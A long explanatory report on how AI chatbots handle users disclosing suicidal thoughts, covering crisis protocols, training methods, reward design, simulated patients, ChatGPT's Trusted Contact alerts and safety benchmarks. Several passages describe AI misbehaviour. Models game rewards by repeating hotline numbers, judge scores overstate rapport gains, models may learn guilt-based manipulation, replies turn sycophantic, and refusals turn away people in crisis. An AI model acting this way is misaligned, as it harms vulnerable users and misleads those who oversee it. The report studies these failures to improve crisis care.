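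The protocol sorts posts into three levels of concern. At the highest level, the model says plainly that it is worried, acknowledges the person's distress, gives 988 and emergency options, and urges them to contact someone who can be with them. It ends by asking whether they are safe and can reach one of these supports. This reply should stay under about 150 words and contain no coping exercises or problem-solving. At the middle level, the model asks about suicidal thoughts and may suggest a way to cope. At the lowest, it helps with whatever the person asked and raises suicide only if the post calls for it.

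Some of the improvement probably occurs because the protocol includes instructions to address suicide risk and point to human help, and the judge counts failing to do either as a fault. A short reply also has less room for mistakes. But the drop is large enough to suggest that clear instructions prevent many bad replies.

It is less clear that the highest level would produce a good conversation. In Gould's 2025 interviews, callers who felt that a counsellor had solved problems with them did better, but this protocol forbids problem-solving when the danger is greatest. That rule may be prudent for a single message, but if the man in the example answers that he is safe tonight and doesn't want to contact anyone, the model needs something else to offer him.

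#### Why removing refusal was not enough

A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. Goel and colleagues compared these numbers for harmful and harmless requests, none about suicide, and found a pattern associated with refusal. In Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, which refused most often, the same pattern helped predict whether the model would turn away a person who disclosed suicidal thoughts. Suppressing the pattern reduced those refusals, to under 1% in Llama. Refusing harmful requests and turning away suicidal users therefore seem to share a mechanism.

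But suppressing refusal raised response risk in five of the six comparisons, even though the refusals had themselves been bad replies. In all six, the models named the risk of suicide or self-harm less often. On a set of Reddit posts that included all those Llama had refused, its response risk rose from 48.2% to 71.9%.

The protocol suppressed refusal, but it made replies safer largely through a separate mechanism. When the researchers partly restored the refusal pattern in Phi-4-mini while it was following the protocol, the model refused 10.5% of Reddit posts, up from 1.7%. Response risk stayed at 3.7%, compared with 44.7% without the protocol.

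These experiments covered two small models, and an AI judge scored the replies. Each test had one post and one reply, and the people who wrote the posts were addressing other people, not a chatbot. The study therefore can't show whether a model following the protocol would withdraw later in a conversation, or whether its replies would lead anyone to seek help.

### Withholding the dangerous part

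A protocol helps only if someone includes it in the model's instructions. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, did much better with the Claude.ai prompt than without it in Anthropic's longer test conversations. Training can build the behaviour into the model, so that users also get it in apps whose developers never wrote a crisis protocol.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, describes how to train a model to decline only the unsafe part of a request, an approach called safe completion. Traditional refusal training teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable and then answer or decline, while safe-completion training focuses on whether the answer is acceptable.

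OpenAI first trains the model on examples of reasoning through the company's written safety policies. It then uses reinforcement learning, giving each answer a numerical reward. The reward falls in proportion to how harmful the answer is, and rises if the answer helps the user directly or, when that isn't safe, points them to something else useful.

OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and much more helpful. When it failed, its answers were less harmful than o3's.

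Safe completion offers less guidance when a message contains no dangerous request, as with the man in the example. A bland reply would be safe in that it gives him nothing he could use to harm himself, but it might miss that he is in danger.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the refusal but adjusts the model as it runs so that it explains the refusal and offers constructive alternatives. The two approaches could produce much the same reply to a request for a suicide method, but they differ for a disclosure, because a well-explained refusal would still turn the man away.

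### Imitating replies that experts wrote

The most direct way to teach a model to reply well is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example replies. OpenAI's clinicians wrote some ideal replies for the October 2025 retraining. *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) shows how this method can go wrong when the examples are too uniform.

They wrote 14 model replies based on methods such as psychological first aid and safety planning, and a psychology expert reviewed them. Each reply declines the request, offers a short calming or self-help step, gives outside resources and ends supportively. They matched the replies to 8,019 prompts about suicide, drugs, violence, weapons and sexual crimes, and fine-tuned the model Qwen 3.5 27B on most of the pairs. For comparison, they gave the original model detailed instructions for writing the same kind of reply.

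The fine-tuned model gave outside resources in 99.8% of its replies, up from 64.8% for the original model with a minimal prompt. But its replies were less relevant to what the person had written, scoring 3.37 out of 5, down from 3.90. The original model with detailed instructions did better overall, giving resources in 95.2% of its replies and scoring 4.52 for relevance.

Measured only by referrals, fine-tuning worked almost perfectly, but the model's replies were formulaic. It treated some harmless questions as crises, offered resources that didn't fit, and sometimes mistook a victim or witness for someone planning to do harm. Barmina and colleagues attribute the lower relevance of its replies to the lack of variety in the training replies.

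Every example in the dataset also teaches the model to decline. Declining makes sense when someone asks for a weapon, but a person who says they want to die may not have asked for anything. The team used an AI judge to score the replies, after checking it against two people's ratings of 50 answers. All the test conversations were one message long.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a related problem in general safety training. When its developers trained a model to prefer human-written refusals, it refused too often and lost some of its other abilities. They avoided this by prompting the model to write the refusals itself and training on those. Developers could try the same with crisis replies. The model would draft replies that followed a protocol supplied by clinicians, who would then keep the good ones. These replies would fit each message better than 14 templates could.

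### Choosing between two replies

It is often easier to recognise a good reply than to write one. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a person or a model compares two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Training then makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, by minimising this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [change for the preferred reply − change for the rejected reply])

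Each "change" is how much the log-probability of that reply has risen since training began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that affects how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss shrinks as the gap between the two changes grows.

The formula doesn't account for why someone preferred a reply, so if raters tend to choose longer replies, the model may learn to write at length. *LLUMI* (2026) trained a model to help people write supportive replies to mental health posts, using people's ratings of readability, empathy, connection, actionability and safety. A second round of training on 675 pairs increased the average reply from 239 words to 331, compared with 215 for the original replies from the online community. Replies of that length may be fine on a forum, but 331 words is more than twice the limit that Goel's clinicians set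 for a person in crisis.

A single overall preference can also hide a conflict between goals. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) trained a separate reward model to score replies on each of six goals: empathy, safety, active listening, self-motivated change, trust and patient autonomy. It then trained a language model on all six combined. In blind comparisons, clinicians consistently preferred this model's replies. The study covered therapy questions in general, but the approach suits crises because the goals conflict there too. When the man declines to contact his sister, respecting his autonomy means accepting his answer, but safety may require the model to raise the subject again.

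Developers also need to check the judge, whether it is a person or a model. *MentalHospital* (2026) used clinicians' choices to train an AI evaluator of psychiatric consultations. When the evaluator was unsure, a clinician picked the best of five candidate ratings with explanations, and DPO trained the evaluator to prefer that one. Human experts scored 1.22 out of 5 for empathy, while Llama-3-8B, a small language model, scored 2.05. But the experts identified the patient's disorder 83% of the time, compared with 6% for the model. A developer who rewarded only empathy on this scale would therefore favor the model over the experts, despite its much less accurate diagnoses.

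### What each reward would teach

Reinforcement learning depends even more on the scoring, because the model generates many replies and training shifts it towards whatever scores well. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. It then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

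Here is an illustration with invented scores. Suppose a model drafts three replies to the man who thinks his family would be better off without him:

- Reply A gives a crisis line's number and nothing else.
- Reply B tells him warmly that he is not a burden and can talk for as long as he likes. It mentions nobody else.
- Reply C responds to what he wrote and asks whether he is thinking of killing himself tonight. It asks whether his sister knows, offers to help him text her or a crisis line, and says it will stay with him until someone answers.

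The referral reward gives one point for any mention of human help. The approval reward predicts how highly the user would rate the reply, from 0 to 1. The combined rubric has seven points: one for responding to what he wrote, two for asking directly about suicide, one for naming a specific person or service, two for helping him make contact, and one for staying. The number in brackets is the difference between the reply's score and the average score of the three replies.

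| Reply | Referral reward | Approval reward | Combined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: number only | 1 (+0.33) | 0.2 (−0.4) | 1 (−2.3) |
| B: warm, no referral | 0 (−0.67) | 0.9 (+0.3) | 2 (−1.3) |
| C: asks, helps and stays | 1 (+0.33) | 0.7 (+0.1) | 7 (+3.7) |

The referral reward gives A and C the same score. If the model already writes replies like A more often, training will mostly reinforce those. They are also easier to get right, since a fixed message with a phone number earns the point every time. If the model can earn the point again on each turn, it will learn to repeat the number, as some of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested did.

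The approval reward favours B, assuming he would enjoy reassurance more than a blunt question about suicide or a suggestion to text his sister. Some people, though, would be relieved to be asked about suicide.

Repeated over weeks, this reward could turn the AI into a substitute confidant. Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people preferred a sycophantic chatbot, which suggests that the risk is real.

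Only the combined rubric clearly favours C, but it scores just the first reply. Suppose the man then says he won't contact his sister or a crisis line. If the rubric keeps giving two points for helping him make contact, the model will learn to press him on every turn, and if the points stop once he refuses, the model will learn to drop the subject. A better rubric would score the whole conversation and give credit for finding out what is stopping him and for returning to the subject later, especially if the danger grows.

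### Practising on simulated people

To score whole conversations, developers have the model talk to simulated users, which are language models playing people in distress. They do this because they can't let an untested model practise on thousands of people in crisis.

The most detailed recent example comes from Google DeepMind and concerns psychiatric intake interviews, not crisis chats. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mainly on simulated medical and psychiatric interviews, including more than 48,000 psychiatric scenarios. Each simulated patient's mood and openness changed with the conversation. A patient might play down a problem at first and reveal it only after the model had built some trust, so the model could not succeed by running through a checklist.

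Another model scored each finished interview. In simplified form, the reward was:

reward = 3 × clinical score − safety penalties − penalties for technical errors and excessive length

The clinical score ran from 0 to 1 and covered diagnosis, planning, communication and other skills. The penalty was 2 points for missing a warning sign and 1.5 for under-triage, which means recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

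The researchers tested the model on 256 difficult simulated cases. Under-triage fell from 30.5% to 12.9%, and missed warning signs fell from 10.9% to 6.2%. In a separate test, psychiatrists played the patients, and other psychiatrists rated the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. The raters scored the trained model higher in 46 of 60 pairs. Skills learned with simulated patients therefore carried over to conversations with people, although those people were acting.

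The trained model still under-triaged about one case in eight, often when the patient hid a crisis behind an ordinary physical complaint. A filter that scans replies for dangerous content can't catch this, because the error is that the model failed to ask a question. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest adding a checklist outside the model that keeps the interview open until it has covered the essential safety questions.

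#### Adapting the reward to a crisis

A developer could not reuse this reward unchanged for crisis conversations, because an excellent interview that underestimates the urgency can outscore a mediocre one that gets it right. An interview with a clinical score of 0.9 would receive 2.7 points, or 1.2 after the penalty for under-triage. One with a clinical score of 0.35 and the right urgency would receive only 1.05. When a user is in immediate danger, the penalty for failing to seek urgent help should outweigh any points for the rest of the conversation.

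The length penalty would also cause trouble in a crisis chat, because it would reward the model for leaving. The penalty began at 30 turns and reached a full point at 40, which is reasonable for an intake interview that has to finish. Removing it would not be enough if the judge gave more credit for every supportive reply, since the model could then earn points by keeping someone talking indefinitely. The reward should depend on what happens during the conversation, such as whether the person has made a safety plan or told someone, and not on its length.

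Developers also have to watch for reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what they wanted. In the Google study, the automated judge's scores rose most for alliance and communication, from 0.32 to 0.83. The psychiatrists who read the transcripts saw significant improvement in 17 of 18 skills, all except fostering the relationship. The psychiatrists who played patients did notice better rapport, so the gain may have been partly real, but a developer who relied on the automated score would have overestimated it.

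Schmidgall and colleagues warn that training a model to overcome a patient's guardedness could also teach it manipulative shortcuts. In a crisis, a model might learn to get the man to agree to a call by making him feel guilty about his family. That guilt could deepen his belief that he is a burden.

#### Making the simulated person realistic

The simulated user has to react to withdrawal for a model to learn that it does harm. If the user answers a cold referral with "Thanks, I'll call them", the model will learn that cold referrals work, but in the trials of people in real distress, many never contacted the service they were referred to.

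In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing simulators largely ignore the psychological causes of users' behaviour. They built a dataset from 516 psychotherapy cases that describes how each person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another, then trained a simulator to produce conversations that reflect those relationships. It behaved in more varied ways than existing patient simulators and exposed safety failures in long conversations with vulnerable users. Such a simulator could portray someone who feels like more of a burden after a refusal and then says less.

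People often hide that reaction. Someone who feels dismissed may write "ok, thanks" and close the app. *MIMESIS* (2026) offers one way to deal with this. It trains general-purpose agents with a simulated user that produces private thoughts and reactions as well as messages. The developers turn the private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies and use the notes in training, but the agent sees only the visible conversation when it practises. For a crisis model, a note might explain that the man stopped replying because the phone number felt like a dismissal.

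The simulator's designers would still have to decide what makes the simulated man text his sister. If he gives in after the fifth suggestion, the model will learn to nag, and if he always responds to a gentle question, it will learn to rely on one. The trials of helpline referrals provide some evidence for setting these reactions, but their results conflict on whether addressing a person's worries leads to contact. Developers could vary the simulated users so that some agree quickly, some need several conversations and some refuse throughout. The model would then have to learn from each person's answers what to try next.

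## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact: handing over to someone the user knows

A well-trained model can encourage the man in the example to text his sister, but he still has to send the message. Since May 2026, OpenAI itself has been able to contact her if he arranged it beforehand. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the feature as building on the alerts that parents of teenagers could already receive.

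### From enrolment to alert

An adult with a personal ChatGPT account can name one other adult as a trusted contact in the settings. The feature does not work in the shared workspaces that employers and universities use, according to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. The person named gets an invitation with the user's name and email address and an explanation of the role, and has a week to accept.

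Suppose she does, and months later he writes something that OpenAI's monitoring software flags. ChatGPT tells him that OpenAI may notify his sister, and suggests ways he could start the conversation with her himself. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish within an hour. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, his sister gets a short message that includes nothing he wrote. It says that he discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks her to check in.

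| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | He names his sister in the settings | He has never heard of the feature, or has nobody to name |
| Acceptance | She accepts within a week | She misses the invitation or declines |
| Detection | Software flags the conversation | He only hints at the danger, or the software flags a short story |
| Warning | ChatGPT tells him she may hear from OpenAI | He stops writing or removes her as his contact |
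| Review | Trained staff judge how serious it is | They misjudge it or take too long |
| Alert | She gets an email, text, WhatsApp or in-app message | She is asleep |
| Check-in | She contacts him and helps him find more support | She panics, or he doesn't answer |

Small failure rates add up over seven steps. If each step worked 90% of the time (an invented figure) and failed independently of the others, the whole sequence would work less than half the time.

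The criteria for sending an alert may also have narrowed. At launch, OpenAI described alerts about self-harm, but the help page mentions only suicide. OpenAI might therefore not alert the contact about a user who self-injures without wanting to die.

### Finding the feature

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) shows how easily the sequence can fail at enrolment. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, her editor and several other ChatGPT users they asked had never seen a notice about Trusted Contact. When her colleague Megan Lim opened a new account, ChatGPT invited her to pick a voice but did not mention the feature. When Lim asked about it, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after Chatterjee insisted that the feature belonged to ChatGPT.

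OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that Trusted Contact was not available in ChatGPT's voice mode and that the company was working on this. In typed conversations, she said, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up the feature when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. Raila also said OpenAI had seen "good adoption". She gave no numbers, and the company does not seem to have published any for enrolments or alerts. Nobody seems to have evaluated whether the alerts help.

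Suggesting a trusted contact in the middle of a crisis is late, because ChatGPT can't send an alert until the contact has accepted. The invitation might do some good by itself, since a sister who received one at midnight would probably call to ask why. But she would also learn that something was wrong before the user had decided what to tell her. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that, ideally, all users would be offered the feature before they are in an emergency.

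A British university similarly asks all its students, when they register, whether it may notify an emergency contact if it has serious concerns about their mental health. *Notifying university students' emergency contacts in mental health emergencies* (2023) found that 91.2% of 29,799 students agreed in 2020, and 90.4% of 31,998 in 2021. Students with probable depression were less likely to agree (odds ratio 0.63), but the gap was small. If 92% of other students agreed, about 88% of those with probable depression would have. OpenAI would probably enrol far more people at risk by asking every user than by relying on those who find the setting, although people may trust a university more than a chatbot company.

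Some users would still refuse because they fear burdening others. Linton, Biddle and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers to students opting-in to universities notifying emergency contacts*, analysed 320 students' reasons for not opting in. The most common was not wanting to worry their contact (53 students). Another 28 preferred to tell their contact themselves, and 24 had not known that they could opt in.

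Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to enrol when a chatbot suggests it. She also doubted that a chatbot could help someone choose a contact the way a trained clinician does. Ursula Whiteside was more hopeful. She tried the feature and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. Earlier in the year, members of her organisation's peer support groups had told her they wanted an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. But unlike the man in the example, they had already found other people to talk to about suicide.

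### Missed crises and false alarms

An alert goes out only if the software detects the danger, and it can miss danger that the chatbot itself responds to well. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) describes a review of 800 conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash, in which clinicians found 80 high-risk conversations that the safety classifier had not flagged. Ash had still given an appropriate crisis response in 77 of them, so the article counts only the other three as missed by Ash's safeguards. But if Ash had relied on the same classifier to alert relatives, it would have sent no alerts for any of the 80. Some of them might not have been serious enough for an alert under OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI's software may be better. However, the Youth AI Safety Institute tried and failed to trigger alerts from linked teenage accounts, which suggests that ChatGPT can also fail to detect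 danger or deliver an alert.

Human review should catch many of the false alarms. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot of another chatbot, 8% of participants triggered an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that none met the study's criteria for contacting the participant. If the software had messaged relatives without this review, it could have frightened the families of all these participants.

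A false alarm can do lasting damage. The man might have to explain to his sister that he had been writing about a character, and she might take the next alert less seriously. He might also remove her as his contact. OpenAI warns recipients that an alert may not reflect what the person is feeling at that moment. That is honest, but the sister still has to work out how worried to be.

### Consent when it matters

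Agreeing to an alert months in advance isn't quite the same as agreeing to it during a crisis. About six months after registration, more than half of the 2,637 students who answered Linton and colleagues' survey were unsure whether they had opted in. ChatGPT users have to look for the setting, so more of them may remember, but some will have forgotten by the time they are in crisis.

The warning deals with this better than a silent alert would. OpenAI promises that no reviewer will see the conversation and the contact will hear nothing unless the user receives the warning. The man therefore has a chance to ring his sister before OpenAI contacts her, which would be better because she would hear it from him.

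But he may not want his sister to know at all. Users can remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI does not explain what happens if someone does so after the warning. If removal cancels the alert, he can stop it when he most needs someone to check on him. If it doesn't, OpenAI would contact her after he had withdrawn his agreement. Either rule is defensible, but he ought to know which applies before he enrols.

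No one knows whether alerts deter people from confiding in ChatGPT, but two studies give reason to expect that they would deter some. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), 13 of 21 people who used chatbots for their mental health considered it a prime concern that employers, insurers or other third parties might see their chats. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 21.3% had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One explained that if they went into hospital, nobody could look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's.

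Since Trusted Contact is optional, people with such fears can leave it off and keep talking. Those who have enrolled are more likely to be deterred from speaking openly. After one warning, the man would know roughly which words lead a reviewer to look at the conversation, and he could avoid them next time or move to another chatbot. A survey would show how often this happens if it asked users, some weeks after an alert, whether they had held anything back since.

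### What a known person can and cannot do

If a user's trusted contact is his sister, she can stay the night and ask him at breakfast how he is, which a chatbot or a crisis counsellor can't do. She may also know that he gets worse every winter, or that he was fine on Sunday.

Some evidence supports steering people towards someone they know. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, chatbots' suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with higher odds of contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00). Suggestions to seek professional or crisis support had no detectable association with contacting either a professional or a trusted person. Yet nearly everyone who had received a suggestion of professional help approved of it, so approval is a poor guide to whether a suggestion works. The survey relied on people's recollections of the past year, and those with good friends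 may have both talked about them more with the chatbot and contacted them more.

Trusted Contact offers little to people who have nobody to name, and they are the people most likely to have a chatbot as their only confidant. In the same survey, 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to. AI was the only support for 16.3%, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

Other users have named the wrong person. Linton and colleagues note that relatives can be the source of a student's difficulties, and some students feared what their contact would do. Each account allows only one contact. A man who named his girlfriend in June and is suicidal because she left him in October may forget that OpenAI will still message her. If he remembers and picks someone else, that person has to accept before OpenAI can alert them. An alert to a violent partner could put the user in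 danger. OpenAI could reduce these risks by allowing a second contact and asking users every few months whether their choice is still right.

Even a good contact may not know what to do. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* sensibly advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide, listen before trying to solve anything, and agree on when to talk again. It also suggests offering to call a crisis line together, which would let the contact make a warm handoff. It assures contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe.

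It suggests that she keep the conversation general at first, perhaps by telling him she has been thinking about him. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the design, because he already knows that OpenAI may have contacted her and might find her approach evasive.

An earlier programme, the Youth-Nominated Support Team, prepared people for this role much more thoroughly. In a trial, teenagers in hospital because of suicide risk named adults who would support them afterwards. Social Programs That Work's *Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II* describes weekly calls from staff to those adults for three months. According to *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality*, from the suicide prevention resource centre SPRC, 13 of the teenagers who got the usual treatment had died 11 to 14 years later, compared with two of those in the programme, out of 448 participants. SPRC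 cautions that so few deaths make it very difficult to draw conclusions. The result gives some reason to support the people whom users nominate, but it is much weaker evidence for sending someone a single message with a link to advice.

OpenAI also doesn't describe a step in which the contact confirms that she has seen the alert. That makes it a cold handoff, though the company gives the referral to the helper instead of the person in danger. If his sister could press a button to say that she was calling him, ChatGPT could tell him. If she hadn't pressed it after 15 minutes, ChatGPT could help him reach someone else.

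### Why companies rarely call the emergency services

News coverage in May 2026 reported that AI companies seldom send suicide-related cases to emergency responders. The claim comes from *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies. The original claim is stronger than "seldom", because Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that was passing cases of suicide or self-harm to law enforcement or directly to human support, rather than telling users where to find help.

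Saltz and Leibowicz relied on public documents from before Trusted Contact existed, so their statement would need updating if a nominated relative counts as human support. They do not seem to have counted OpenAI's alerts to parents, which already existed. Companies could also have made exceptions without publishing them.

The primer quotes OpenAI as saying in August 2025 that it might refer imminent threats to other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. The people consulted for the primer were also concerned that a police response can be dangerous, particularly for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Some people with experience of suicidal crises avoid helplines for fear of being held in hospital against their will. Crisis lines accept some of that risk when they send help without consent, but their counsellors have usually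 talked to the caller first.

Police may still visit a user who has a Trusted Contact, because OpenAI advises contacts to ring the emergency services if they think the person may be in immediate danger. The reviewers who have seen the conversation therefore leave that decision to someone who hasn't, such as the user's sister. If she rings him six times without an answer, she has to guess whether he is asleep. Reviewers could help her by indicating how urgent the danger seemed, though this would reduce his privacy somewhat, and users could choose in advance whether to allow it.

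### A crisis line or a member of staff instead

A button that calls 911 or a crisis hotline with one press avoids several of these problems. The user doesn't need to have enrolled or to have a friend who is awake, and nobody they know has to find out. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at the college, offers such a button when it detects suicidal thoughts.

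But the user has to press the button, which many people in the trials of helpline referrals did not do. The line may also be busy, in which case OpenAI advises users to keep trying or switch to text or chat. And unlike a sister, the counsellor will normally be gone when the call ends.

People also disagree about immediate contact with a human. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who has disclosed suicidal thoughts. Connecting the person to a human immediately came first for 21.8% and last for 24.8%. Participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that gave resources or brought in a human over replies that continued the conversation. This preference was less than half as strong among those who had had such thoughts, and almost absent among those with two or more signs of high risk. The case was hypothetical,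 but the result suggests that the people in most danger would be the least likely to press a button to contact a human.

Staff who watch the conversations can act without waiting for the user. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 got the chatbot and 104 went on a waiting list. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. If each intervention involved a different person, staff stepped in for about one in seven Therabot users.

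Staff also stepped in 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. A relative or crisis counsellor couldn't do this, because they never see what the chatbot wrote. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group than among people on the waiting list, but the trial tested the chatbot and its human supervision together, so it can't show how the chatbot would have done alone. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that trials of this kind also tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions.

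Noticing that a user is in danger doesn't guarantee reaching them. The clinicians monitoring Sona reached fewer than half of the participants they tried to contact. Someone the user knows, such as a sister, is probably more likely to get an answer than a clinician the user has never met.

Therabot's level of supervision is easy to provide in a trial with about a hundred users. OpenAI's estimates imply that perhaps 1.8 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of them (an invented figure), the work would take 300,000 hours a week, or about 7,500 full-time staff. That is a lot of people to hire and train, but not obviously too many for a company with more than a billion users. Talking to each person would take far longer than reading what they wrote, and staff would need somewhere to refer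 them afterwards.

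## Measuring whether a handoff works

A company that adds alerts, a crisis button or a team of reviewers should find out whether these lead more people to reach help. Most published tests measure what a model writes to someone pretending to be in crisis, which is easier. These tests catch real faults, but a model could get full marks on all of them even if no user went on to speak to another person.

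### How a simulated conversation becomes a score

A simulated user talks with the chatbot under test, and a clinician or another model then grades the conversation against a rubric of good and bad behaviours. The best-documented test of this kind is VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health). Spring Health, an American mental health company, led much of its development and released the code for anyone to use.

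The current version, described in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), has 100 personas. Clinicians set 30% at high risk of suicide, 30% at medium, 30% at low and 10% at none, so that false alarms show up too. Each persona has an age, a history, a degree of isolation and a way of disclosing. Some say plainly that they want to die, while others only hint at it, perhaps after many messages. The model playing the persona improvises its replies to the chatbot for up to 30 turns. It can end the conversation early if continuing seems unlikely to help, and many simulated users did so in apparent frustration.

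The judge, also a language model, then answers up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions, starting with those about the most serious faults. The first fault it finds in each of five areas sets that area's rating to either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal but low potential for harm". A chatbot with no faults in an area is rated "best practice". Narrow questions make judges more consistent and let the developer see which fault lowered the rating.

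Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked the method in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* by having six Spring Health clinicians rate 90 conversations from an earlier version with ten personas. Three clinicians rated each conversation. The chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro.

| Area | What the judge looks for | Clinicians' ratings of "high potential for harm" |
|---|---|---|
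| Detects potential risk | Notices signs that the user may be suicidal | 1.5% |
| Confirms risk | Asks directly about suicidal thoughts or safety | 53.7% |
| Guides to human care | Gives crisis resources, encourages contact with people, deals with barriers | 49.6% |
| Supportive conversation | Collaborates, and validates without reinforcing suicidal thinking | 0.7% |
| Follows AI boundaries | Does not diagnose, replace human help or supply harmful content | 13.7% |

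These chatbots almost always noticed the danger, but in about half the ratings they did not ask about it. Mishara's monitors had found that human helpers also did not ask about it in about half of crisis calls.

#### Can a model do the judging?

The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. This agreement is good enough for a developer to run the test before every release. Belli and colleagues put the cost at around $220 per provider.

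Clinicians disagreed more often about guidance to human care (34% of the time) than they did overall (25%). When two clinicians disagreed about anything, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two extremes. The four AI judges that Bentley and colleagues tried caught only 77% to 85% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus classified as harmful.

Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated people's communication 2.9 out of 5 on average. Each simulated person had instructions on how openly to disclose, but the clinicians' judgment of how openly they did so matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. A developer therefore can't be sure how often the test shows a chatbot responding to someone like the man in the example, who hints and doesn't know why he is writing.

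#### The scores so far

Belli and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They report a grid of 20 figures for each model instead of a single score, which preserves detail but makes it hard to say which model is safest.

Spring Health has publicised a single score for its AI tool, which helps members prepare for a first therapy session. Mathew reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the tool scored 82 out of 100, up from 76. The number deserves some caution because the company was grading its own product on a test it had helped to write. The first result showed that the tool gave people too little support between detecting a risk and a human clinician taking over, which is the gap a warm handoff is meant to cover. The team raised the score by rewriting its protocols for that gap.

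The personas are public and fixed, so a developer could tune a model to them without making it any better with real people. Belli and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that no independent party checks the scores companies report.

### Spotting distress, then stopping short

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, 9 October 2026) reports on new research showing that chatbots spot distress well but often fail to refer users to resources. A benchmark published by Scale AI the same month shows what such a failure consists of.

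*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) uses 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. For each one, a clinician revised a model's draft list of what a good reply should do and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. A tested model's score is the share of the total weight it earns. In an invented list for the man in the example, asking about suicide might carry 15 points, naming a crisis service 10 and acknowledging his pain 5. A reply that acknowledged his pain and named a crisis service but didn't ask about suicide would score 15 out of 30, or 50%.

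Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest of the 25 models, at 88.4%, and the median score was 71.4%. Replies that clinicians wrote or revised scored 98.7%, but the clinicians had the list in front of them.

Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model had met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of these, the model missed at least one step for connecting the person with help. The rate was 15.9% for Muse Spark 1.2 and 69.6% for the weakest model.

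In a random sample of 200 of these incomplete conversations, the model still gave the user some route to human help in 94.5%, and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. If the sample is typical, models left the user with no route in about 2% of the crises they fully recognised. The usual fault was generic or partial guidance. That is a milder failing than TIME's headline suggests, but it is serious if, as the trials of helpline referrals indicate, many people do nothing when given only a phone number.

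Models did best on criteria about what to avoid. The median model met 98.2% of the criteria on not moralising and 94.5% on avoiding harmful content, but only 46% on de-escalation. Scores barely changed with the user's situation, ranging from 70.0% for someone planning suicide or self-harm to 71.9% for someone already acting on such thoughts. One model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, mostly when users were agitated and hardly ever when they described a plan. A test that rewarded refusals would have counted each of these empty responses as a pass.

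#### Disagreement about what a good reply is

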